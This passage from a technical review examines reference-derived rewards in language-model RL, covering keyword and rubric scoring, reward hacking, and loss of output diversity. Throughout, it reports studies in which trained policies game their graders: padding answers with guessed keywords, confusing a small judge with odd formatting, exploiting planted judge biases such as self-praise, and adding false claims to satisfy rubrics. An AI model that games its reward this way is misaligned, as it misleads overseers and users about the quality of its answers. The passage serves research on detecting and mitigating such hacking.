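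*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) mixes tasks so that each update reflects all of them, to help prevent one skill from getting worse while another improves. Software engineering still had its own stage because its rollouts take so long that they would hold up the rest of the batch. A separate RLHF stage followed, to improve instruction-following and general conversation quality.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a single stage that covers maths, code, chat and safety, with 16 rollouts per prompt. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA later ran RLVR and RLHF jointly, sending each sample to the verifier or reward model for its environment. This is the same design as in the small mixed runs, on a far larger scale. NVIDIA then uses the resulting model as the starting point for specialized teacher models.

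These reports show that joint training is practical for a large model, but not how much each task gains or loses from the others. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) notes that most published recipes have the same gap, because they train on a mixture and report only the combined effect. To separate the effects, it trains five adapters (small sets of added weights) for the 120-billion-parameter model, each on one kind of task. An adapter trained only on single-turn requests gained 8.3 points on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations. Another, trained on questions about PDF documents, gained 8.0 points on AutomationBench, although its training included no API tools. Skills can evidently carry over between quite different tasks, but separate training can't show whether the tasks would interfere in a joint run.

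## How models exploit reference-derived rewards

On any mix of tasks, a model learns to write whatever raises its reward, which is not always what a reader would want. Advocates of references hope to limit this reward hacking by tying the reward to a good answer that stays the same throughout training. Jiang and colleagues say that RLVRR greatly reduces reward hacking because it scores responses with fixed rules. In the evidence so far, references make some exploits harder but leave others open, depending on how the trainer compares a response with the reference.

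### Counting keywords

In one run, Jiang and colleagues replaced RLVRR's content formula with the share of keywords that appear anywhere in the response. The model learned to write excessively long answers, and its average on the five open-ended benchmarks was 17.8, compared with 31.1 for the full method. The 17.8 average was slightly lower than the 18.1 scored by a model trained with no content reward.

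Suppose a patient asks about a drug's side effects, and the reference gives the keywords "nausea", "headache" and "rash" in that order. The table compares the two ways of scoring this key point.

| Response | Share of keywords present | RLVRR's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Names only nausea | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Names all three once, in order | 1 | 1 |
| Names all three twice, in order | 1 | 3/6 |
| Names all three once, in reverse order | 1 | 1/3 |
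| Names thirty side effects, with these three in order | 1 | 1 |
| Says the drug never causes nausea, headache or rash | 1 | 1 |

Repeating keywords doesn't raise the share of reference keywords matched or lower the reward, but guessing does raise the share. A policy that has learned only one of the three side effects, nausea, can list thirty common ones and will probably include the other two. A length check in the style reward may be too weak to prevent this. If the check has a weight of 0.4, failing it lowers the final reward by 0.2, while raising the share from 1/3 to 1 adds 0.33.

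RLVRR's formula penalizes repeated and out-of-order keywords, which makes padding riskier because long answers tend to contain both. Three keywords in random order score 2/3 on average. Jiang and colleagues' run dropped both penalties together, so it doesn't show which matters more.

The last two rows of the table still get full marks under RLVRR's formula. A long list of guesses scores as high as a false sentence built around the right keywords, like the ones in the kidney example.

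Jiang and colleagues' main evidence that RLVRR resists hacking is the length of responses during training. With RLVRR, length rose early and then levelled off, while training with the reward model kept favoring longer responses. This advantage is real but partly built in, because RLVRR's style checks reward a length close to the reference's and the reward model has no such target.

### Warnings from summarization and translation

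Optimizing harder for similarity to a reference can eventually lower quality, as happened with ROUGE, an earlier metric that measures word overlap with a reference. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI researchers sampled many summaries of the same post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. As they sampled more, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when a reward model chose the summary.

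ROUGE also became less informative as the model improved. When comparing two summaries from the supervised model, it matched human preferences about 57% of the time. For summaries from the model trained on human feedback, which people already preferred to the references, the match rate fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance. This fits the earlier suggestion that word overlap stops helping once the policy writes better than its references.

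The problem also occurred without a reference. Light training against the reward model improved summaries, but heavy training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

The most extreme failure involved a learned metric that takes the reference as input. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned ordinary translation models with minimum risk training, using one of several metrics as the reward in each run. With BLEURT as the reward for English–German, the BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The model had started to produce almost the same garbled hotel review whatever the source sentence was. On a test set of 3,003 sentences, one version appeared 689 times and a near-copy 386 times. These outputs got high BLEURT scores even against unrelated references, so giving the metric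 a reference did not ensure that the score depended on how well the output matched it.

The researchers traced the failure partly to training data. Hotel reviews were common in the translation corpus, which made them easy for the model to produce, and BLEURT's own training data came from similar sources. The failure also depended on the language pair. For translation into English, training on BLEURT improved several other metrics.

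BARTScore, another metric in the study, uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text. It failed in every language pair. In one setting, it measured how probable the reference was given the translation, which is close to the likelihood rewards that recent methods use. The policy found endings that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score. Likelihood rewards for reasoning could similarly fail to penalize useless text, although they usually take the probabilities from the policy or a copy of it.

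Yan and colleagues found two remedies. One was to mix in the ordinary supervised loss, which compares the output with the reference token by token. The other was to average BLEURT with a second metric. When the second metric was BERTScore, the model stopped repeating itself and its output was as varied as the human translations.

### What has changed since then

Policies now learn far more before reinforcement learning starts, so they no longer have to learn to write from word-overlap rewards. The models Chang and colleagues trained with BLEU as a reward improved instead of collapsing. Language models have also replaced small networks such as BLEURT for many comparisons, and a trainer can instruct them on what to look for.

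A language model can still misjudge a response when it is given the correct answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5B Qwen model on school maths problems. The judge, a model of the same size, saw the problem, the correct answer and the response, and graded correctness from 1 to 5. The policy solved 37.5% of test problems before training and 1.9% afterwards, while the judge's grades rose. The policy had learned to add odd formatting that confused the judge. When a program checked the answers instead, the same training raised accuracy to 72.9%. The judge was very small, so this result is close to a worst case.

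References do reduce hacking in other settings. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. Their simplest reward scored only the structure of the output and favored refusals. A much larger model classed 42.6% of responses from a 2B model trained on this reward as reward hacking. Adding keyword matching against reference answers cut the rate to 25.5% for the 2B model, and from 18.3% to 11.9% for a 32B model.

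Adding a second keyword check, for evidence from the image, raised the 2B model's hacking rate again, to 27.7%. Models could pass this check by naming plausible objects that weren't in the image. On questions about charts, a judge that checked the meaning of the evidence reduced hacking. This comparison suggests that an extra check helps only if it is harder to satisfy dishonestly than honestly, though the evidence is limited because the two checks ran on different tasks.

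### Rubrics that reward adding more

Rubrics made from references have a weakness similar to that of keyword counting. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used medical and science rubrics from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics generated from reference responses. They trained a 7B Qwen assistant with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they asked three frontier models whether the assistant deserved the credit it had newly earned on individual criteria.

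With the weak judge, the share of new credits on medical prompts that all three models rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% later. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges mistakenly accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that the response only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact point. In the bicarbonate example, a judge might accept 150 mEq even though the response left out the four-hour period.

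A stronger judge can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. When given the rubric, the three frontier models preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. LLM judges usually favor longer answers, so length bias is unlikely to explain their preference for the original model's shorter ones.

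The rubrics give 90.2% of their weight to things a response should contain and only 8.6% to things it should avoid or get right, so adding a sentence is more likely to gain reward than to lose it. During training, answers became much longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, and they did not test rebalanced rubrics. HealthBench gives 76.1% of its weight to what a response contains, so longer answers may also explain some of the HealthBench gains from training on rubrics.

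*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes the opposite imbalance, in which rewards penalize unsupported statements but not missing ones. A policy can then avoid mistakes by saying very little, and one model's responses became much shorter in the first training steps. A reward for advice to a patient needs to penalize both omissions and false additions.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this visible by planting one known bias at a time. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. The first grades a response against the rubric, and the second looks only for the planted feature. The training reward is

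$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the first judge's grade, b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if not, and α is 0.5 in the main runs. The team tracks the two parts separately, so it can see the total rise while the clean grade stalls or falls.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and on HealthBench, with four planted biases that gave a bonus for particular words (lexical), a particular structure (format), a particular kind of friendly closing (tone), and praise of the response itself. They defined the onset of hacking as the step at which the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the rewarded feature had become common in high-scoring responses. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds for these two conditions and used the most frequent result.

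The last column shows the trained model's score on IFBench for instruction-following and on HealthBench for health. The untrained model scored 31.7 and 42.8.

| Task | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Lexical | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
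| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Lexical | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature is associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 10% of good answers and 17% of bad ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.10/0.90 ≈ 0.11 and 0.17/0.83 ≈ 0.20, and their ratio is about 0.54. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in good and bad answers.

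Within each task, the policy exploited biases with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues explain that training on the clean grade also makes a feature more common if it often accompanies good answers. But the early exploits had ratios from 0.91 to 1.09, which indicate almost no association. The results better fit the narrower claim that a policy takes longer to exploit a feature that tends to accompany bad answers. The order also doesn't hold across tasks, since lexical bias has the highest ratio for instructions, but the policy exploited it later than two of the health biases.

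Two of the eight runs, tone on instruction-following and format on HealthBench, showed no hacking. The team suspects that the policy so rarely produced these features on those tasks that it almost never received the bonus, and that longer training might have changed the result. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), a study of judges that compare maths answers with a reference, likewise found that the flaw a policy exploits first is usually one that the policy already tends to produce and the judge tends to accept.

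Once hacking began, most features became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps, but the format bias spread more slowly. When the team asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the required format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. A shortcut that is harder for the model to produce gives the trainer more time to notice it.

All six hacked models scored lower on their own task than the model trained without a planted bias, and four of them scored below the untrained model. Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. Arena-Hard scores did not reliably reveal the damage, so good scores from an LLM judge on a general benchmark don't rule out hacking. Among the models trained on health, the self-praising one scored 8.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 10.6 for the one trained without a planted bias. Among those trained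 on instructions, the self-praising one scored higher, 10.5 compared with 8.5.

CHERRL's bonus is large and always the same, while a real judge's bias is usually weaker and less consistent. The steps at which hacking began in CHERRL therefore don't predict when it would begin in an ordinary run.

### Limiting how far the policy can go

Ackermann and colleagues compared the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy drifts, with gradient regularization, which changes the training objective to

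$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi) - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

where J is the expected reward, φ the policy's parameters and γ the strength of the penalty. The gradient's length measures how steeply the reward changes when the parameters change. The idea is that many exploits lie on narrow peaks, where a small change in formatting makes a large difference to the grade, while a correct answer stays correct when the policy rewords it. The penalty steers training away from the peaks without tying the policy to its starting point.

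The table shows the percentage of the school maths problems that each model solved.

| Reward | Policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| LLM judge | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| LLM judge | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Both penalties prevent the 1.5B model's collapse. When a program is the checker, the KL penalty lowers the smaller model's score by 8 points, which supports the view that this penalty is most useful when the reward is unreliable. Gradient regularization does better in every row and adds little computation time compared with sampling. Even so, no model trained with the judge does as well as the same model trained with the program and no penalty.

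The results come from small models, and the supporting theory assumes continuous actions instead of words. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that their method could favor an exploit that lies on a broad plateau. Writing longer answers may be one such exploit, because if a judge scores longer answers higher almost everywhere, there is no narrow peak to avoid.

### Changing the reward

Using several references is a weak defense against reward exploitation. RLVRR counts only the best match for each key point, so an extra reference can raise a response's content reward but never lower it. This gives a flawed response another chance to match. Using three references instead of one raised Jiang and colleagues' average by only 0.4 points.

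A stronger judge helps more but costs more. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the evaluation judge costs about twenty times as much per token as the training judge, GPT-4o-mini. Yang, Guo and colleagues propose a cheaper defense, leaving out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step. The judge scores all rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, but the model can't earn reward from any single criterion at every step.

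Randomly dropping criteria has less effect when some of them are near-duplicates. If two criteria test the same requirement and the trainer drops each independently with probability 0.5, the requirement disappears only a quarter of the time. Dropping the two together removes it half the time.

On science questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8B model peaked at 67.5% near step 200 without dropout, then fell by 21.5 points by step 600. When dropout removed half the criteria, the score peaked at 69.8% and fell by 16.4 points. Averaged over the last 200 steps, the score was 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% with it. On medical questions, the gain from dropout was only 2 points. Dropout slows the decline, but stopping training near the peak would have helped much more.

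It is hard to know when to stop training, because the training reward keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a test that needs no second judge. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those responses become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the frontier models' scores peaked.

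Wang and colleagues instead built an agent that searches the training logs for new habits and compares early responses with late ones. The agent had access to the total reward but not the planted bonus. The better of two versions detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined each step separately found nothing in three of the runs.

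Once trainers notice an exploit, they can penalize it, but it may return in another form. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds written penalties during training on creative writing. Three of them target excessive length by penalizing too many scenes, repeats of the same confrontation, and multiple epilogues. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tries to reduce opportunities for exploits from the start. It checks criteria with programs where possible and shows the judge only the context that each remaining criterion requires.

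## Whether references limit diversity and quality

A fixed reference can also penalize good answers that take a different approach. Suppose one rollout tells the worried patient, "A kidney cyst is like a freckle: common with age and not dangerous. You can forget about it." Many patients would find this more reassuring than either reference in the earlier example, because it explains that the finding is normal. It shares no two-word run with the references, so its BLEU score is 0. RLVRR's search finds only one keyword, "kidney", which gives a content reward of 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17. The answer passes all three style checks, so its final reward is 0.58, which is lower than the 0.75 for the dangerous answer that tells the patient the cyst is cancer.

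A policy trained with reference-derived rewards might learn to give the same kind of answer every time, and it might never write better than whoever wrote the references.

Some narrowing happens with any fixed reward. If training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

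If two answers start out equally probable and earn rewards of 1 and 0.9, then with β = 0.04 the first is e^2.5 ≈ 12 times as probable as the second at the optimum. Real runs stop well short of this optimum and GRPO rescales the rewards, so the formula shows only the direction of the change. The formula also applies to reward models. Rewards differ in how many responses share the top score. Under BLEU, only near-copies of a reference score close to 1, while RLVRR gives the top score to any response with the right keywords and layout.

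### Five answers to each prompt

To test whether RLVRR reduces variety, Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses to every prompt in their five open-ended benchmarks. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which uses BLEU to score each response against the others for the same prompt and averages the results. A lower score means less shared wording. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Model | Main result | Best of five | Self-BLEU |
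|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reward model | 28.8 | 30.8 | 23.9 |
| GRPO, RLVRR | 31.1 | 33.2 | 24.0 |
| Alibaba's own assistant version | 29.3 | 31.0 | 23.7 |

Responses from the model trained with RLVRR share about as much wording with each other as responses from the model trained with a reward model. This is decent evidence that keyword rewards don't make a policy recite one text. It doesn't support the paper's suggestion that RLVRR makes responses more diverse than other rewards do, at least compared with the reward model.

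The best-of-five scores are weak evidence about variety, because RLVRR's lead over the reward model is about the same on them (2.4 points) as in the main results (2.3). The weakest model, with a best-of-five score of 11.1, had the highest Self-BLEU in the test, 27.1. Evidently Self-BLEU can be high because a model writes badly, so a drop during training doesn't necessarily mean that the model's outputs contain more ideas.

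### Creative tasks

Chang and colleagues looked at the creative prompts in WildBench, where a single reference should do the most harm.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 47.2 | 61.9 |
| SFT, one pass | 60.4 | 54.1 | 66.8 |
| GRPO, reward model | 67.2 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 66.7 | 58.4 | 66.4 |
| Developer's own assistant version | 74.4 | 66.5 | 76.1 |

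BLEU trails the reward model by 0.5 points on the 7B model and 3.1 on the 3B, but leads it by 3.1 on Llama. Matching a single reference therefore doesn't seem to reduce creative quality much at this level. But these models are all much weaker than the developers' assistants, and a reference may restrict a policy more if it already writes well. The test also used one response per prompt, so a model that gave every story the same plot could still score well.

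The same study found that trained models often opened their responses the same way across prompts. The 3B model began 51.6% of its responses with "Certainly!" after BLEU training, and 70.6% with "Sure!" after training with a reward model, which uses no reference. The references can't be the source of "Certainly!", because fewer than 1% of them contain it. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a habit from pretraining. The reward model also led to a more uniform layout than BLEU did. On the 7B model, 90.8% of responses used headings, bold text or similar markup after reward-model training, compared with 71.2% after BLEU training and 48.3% after SFT.

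### What Self-BLEU misses

The two references for the kidney question give the patient the same message, but the only two consecutive words they share are "the scan". Five responses that differed this much in wording would have a very low Self-BLEU. So would five differently worded replies to "Should I tell my employer about my illness?" that all recommended telling the employer.

Post-training can make a model's outputs more similar in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt and measured variety of wording by counting distinct n-grams, and variety of meaning by the average distance between sentence embeddings. On story prompts, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in one line of models, while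 variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge still preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. On contested topics, the same line lost 78% of its variety of meaning.

The study can also show which training stage is responsible. The table gives the change in variety of meaning as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Training | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety kept |
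|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning examples from two teacher models | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Broader examples from several sources | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL only, from the base model | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Copying examples from two teachers removed most of the variety. The second line of models started from the first line's SFT model, and broader data restored a median of 40% of the variety that model had lost. These results suggest that SFT on references is riskier for variety than reinforcement learning, and that using a single reference writer is riskier than using several.

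This comparison is limited because none of these runs rewarded similarity to a reference. The RL-only models also kept nearly all their variety on stories, but they beat the base model only about half the time, so training had hardly changed their writing. A base model's variety also includes its mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss in variety remained on one set of programming tasks, compared with 83% on IFEval.

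Self-BLEU also compares a model only with itself. If a million people ask different assistants for a birthday poem, they may get similar poems even if each assistant's own poems vary. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) gives a small example from a divergent thinking test in which models list words: "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most frequent words in all three model families tested. Taking references from a few popular models could increase this overlap, because developers who start from different base models would be training towards the same examples. Testing this would require comparing different teams' models on the same prompts.

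### Rewarding variety directly

Some researchers add variety to the reward. *Creative Priming* (2026) multiplies a response's quality by its difference from the rest of the group, so a response needs both to score well. It also describes a version from an earlier method, DARLING, in which a classifier sorts the G rollouts into sets with the same meaning. The variety factor for rollout i is

$$D_i = \frac{G - n_i}{G - 1}$$

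where $n_i$ is the size of its set. A rollout unlike any other gets 1, and if all the rollouts mean the same thing, they all get 0.

Suppose a group of eight answers contains the freckle answer, the dangerous answer and six paraphrases with full marks, and the trainer measures quality with RLVRR's reward.

| Rollout | RLVRR reward | Variety factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of six paraphrases | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
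| Freckle answer | 0.58 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Dangerous answer | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

The variety factor raises the freckle answer's ranking, but it also moves the dangerous answer to first place. Serious errors are often unusual, so a variety bonus makes any failure to detect them more harmful. A strong judge or a program could provide a safer quality score than keywords.

Policies can exploit variety rewards too. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards stories for differing in genre, tone, style and the names they contain. One version adds a penalty to keep the number of names close to the original model's, because a policy could otherwise raise its reward by using unusually many or few. *RebuttalAgent* (2026) trains a model to answer peer reviewers. Without a diversity reward, its policy produced repetitive, templated replies that still scored well on some parts of the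 reward. The paper therefore adds a bonus for differing from a fixed set of generic replies, which discourages clichés but doesn't require two replies to the same reviewer to differ.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains one policy with explicit mode tokens in the prompt, each meant to produce a different way of answering. A user could then choose an approach instead of relying on random sampling to find one.

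### More references and better ones

A simpler way to allow for different answers is to collect more references, but this helped RLVRR little. Jiang and colleagues gained 0.4 points by using three references instead of one, and about 0.3 of that came from IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow explicit instructions. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where alternative answers should matter more, rose by 0.1 and 0.2. GPT-4o-mini wrote all three references, so they probably differed more in wording than in approach.

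BLEU's agreement with people rose to 74.2% with five references, but a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o already gave more than 72%. Chang and colleagues also compared several sources of references by training Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 hardest prompts. The scores are averages over the four benchmarks in their main results.

| References | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original collection (people and models) | 45.3 |
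| Five per prompt (original plus four models) | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B assistant | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Using all five references, the original and one from each of four models, worked better than using any one model's reference alone, but no better than using the original alone. This suggests choosing one good source before collecting several.

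How good a source of references is depends partly on the reward. References from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, agreed with people only 60.9% of the time, less than the 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro is far more capable, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers BLEU compared them with, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Agreement with Gemini's references was 69.5%. Across five reference models, agreement with people correlated only weakly with training results (0.34), and five models are too few to establish a relationship.

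RLVRR also depends on reference quality. When Jiang and colleagues had Llama3-70B write both the references and the checks, RLVRR's average fell from 31.1 to 28.9. SFT's average fell by a similar amount, from 26.7 to 24.8 with 10,000 examples and from 30.5 to 28.3 with 100,000. Since SFT doesn't use the checks, weaker references probably explain most of RLVRR's loss too. RLVRR still beat SFT, so Jiang and colleagues can fairly call it robust, but its 28.9 is level with the reward model's 28.8. Its advantage over a reward model therefore depended on the source of the references.

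### Can the policy surpass its references?

RLVRR gives no extra reward for improving on a reference, but the references don't strictly limit the policy's quality. Across thousands of references, mistakes vary from prompt to prompt while good habits such as answering the question recur, so training can reinforce the habits more than the mistakes. The policy's own knowledge may also fill gaps in a reference.

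In one case reported by Chang and colleagues, a policy surpassed its teacher. Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.9 overall after BLEU training on references from the Llama-3.1-8B assistant, which scored 40.1. Qwen led on MT-Bench (68.7 to 65.7) and the second version of Arena-Hard (11.9 to 5.8), but was a point behind on each of the other two benchmarks. Qwen also had strengths that Llama lacked, since Alibaba's own assistant version of it reached 51.2. The result shows that a weaker model's references can bring out abilities the policy already has. It is less clear that they could improve a policy that is already using those abilities.

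*Compute as Teacher* provides broader evidence, using pseudo-references. Jayalath and colleagues' trained policies did better than the initial ones on five of six combinations of model and dataset. But the pseudo-references also improved during training, because the method makes new ones from the current rollouts. Progress stops once the rollouts are too alike, so losing variety directly limits quality in this method.

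Jiang and colleagues' main results don't include GPT-4o-mini's own scores, so we don't know whether RLVRR's policies surpass it. Training with a learned reward model can produce outputs better than the references. People preferred summaries from OpenAI's model trained on human feedback to the human-written ones.

### When the judge and the references share a maker

Any claim that a policy matches or beats its references depends on the grader. OpenAI's models both wrote RLVRR's references and judged the results, so some of RLVRR's lead on judged benchmarks could come from its outputs resembling those models' writing.

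*Preference Leakage* measures the effect by training two student models on text from two different teachers and having both teachers judge them. If one teacher gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%. The leakage score averages this excess over both students. It was 23.6% in the basic experiment, where students learned by SFT from the judge's text, and 5.2% when the teachers only chose between responses for DPO. Nobody has measured leakage for RLVRR, but it probably falls between these two scores, because the policy writes its own text and is rewarded for using the teacher's keywords and layout.

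Formatting seems to affect leakage a lot. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their distinctive style, one leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing only the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. RLVRR rewards formatting directly, and its style reward raised scores far more on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard than on IFEval, which uses no judge. Leakage would explain this difference, but so would a real improvement in formatting.

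A judge's bias towards models in its own family can be larger than the differences between methods. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four open model families judge one another's responses. They compared the support each candidate got from its own family's judge with the support it got from the other judges, which separates bias from the candidate's quality. The family judge gave 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support, and controlling for blind human judgments did not reduce the effect. On the Qwen base models, RLVRR's lead over the reward model on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard was 0.8 to 1.6 points. The bias should be smaller for a model trained on references from the judge's family than for a member of that family, but even a fraction of the measured bias could account for leads of that size.

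Better instructions don't reliably stop judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own medical answers 1.22 positions closer to first than other judges did, and the gap was almost the same without the rubric, at 1.26. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias even with objective criteria. It was most severe in pairwise comparison, the format that AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use. Combining judges from several model families reduced the bias.

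Some results suggest that using references from the judge's maker has a modest effect on reference-based training. With an OpenAI judge, BLEU training on references from OpenAI's o4-mini scored only 0.5 points higher than training on Claude's. Changing the judge in Yin and colleagues' experiments lowered the scores but didn't change the ranking, though none of those models were trained with RLVRR. Jiang and colleagues' run with Llama3-70B removes the link to the judge's maker but also uses weaker references, so it's unclear which change made RLVRR lose its lead.

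A judge from another company doesn't remove every kind of circularity. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, that judging without the rubric favors the model from before rubric training. The ranking stayed the same with a judge from a different family. An independent evaluation therefore also needs graders who haven't seen the training criteria.

A blind human evaluation could show how much of RLVRR's gain comes from resemblance to the judge's model family. It would need two RLVRR models trained from the same base, one on GPT-4o-mini's references and one on equally good references from another company's model, plus a model trained with a reward model. Independent raters and GPT-4.1-mini would each compare the same pairs of responses, one from an RLVRR model and one from the reward-model version. Suppose GPT-4.1-mini chose the first RLVRR model's responses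 56% of the time and people chose them 51% of the time, while both chose the second model's responses 51% of the time. About five points of the first model's win rate under GPT-4.1-mini would then come from resemblance to the judge's family.

Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% power takes about 780 pairs with a clear verdict. Chang and colleagues' evaluation had 120, enough to detect a win rate of about 63%. Awuni and colleagues kept the labels of two annotators, who agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. At that rate, an evaluation would need nearly 1,200 pairs per comparison to get 780 clear verdicts. Including the references as unlabeled candidates would test whether the policy surpasses them. Showing annotators five responses to the same prompt and asking how many different approaches or opinions the responses contain would measure the variety that Self-BLEU misses.
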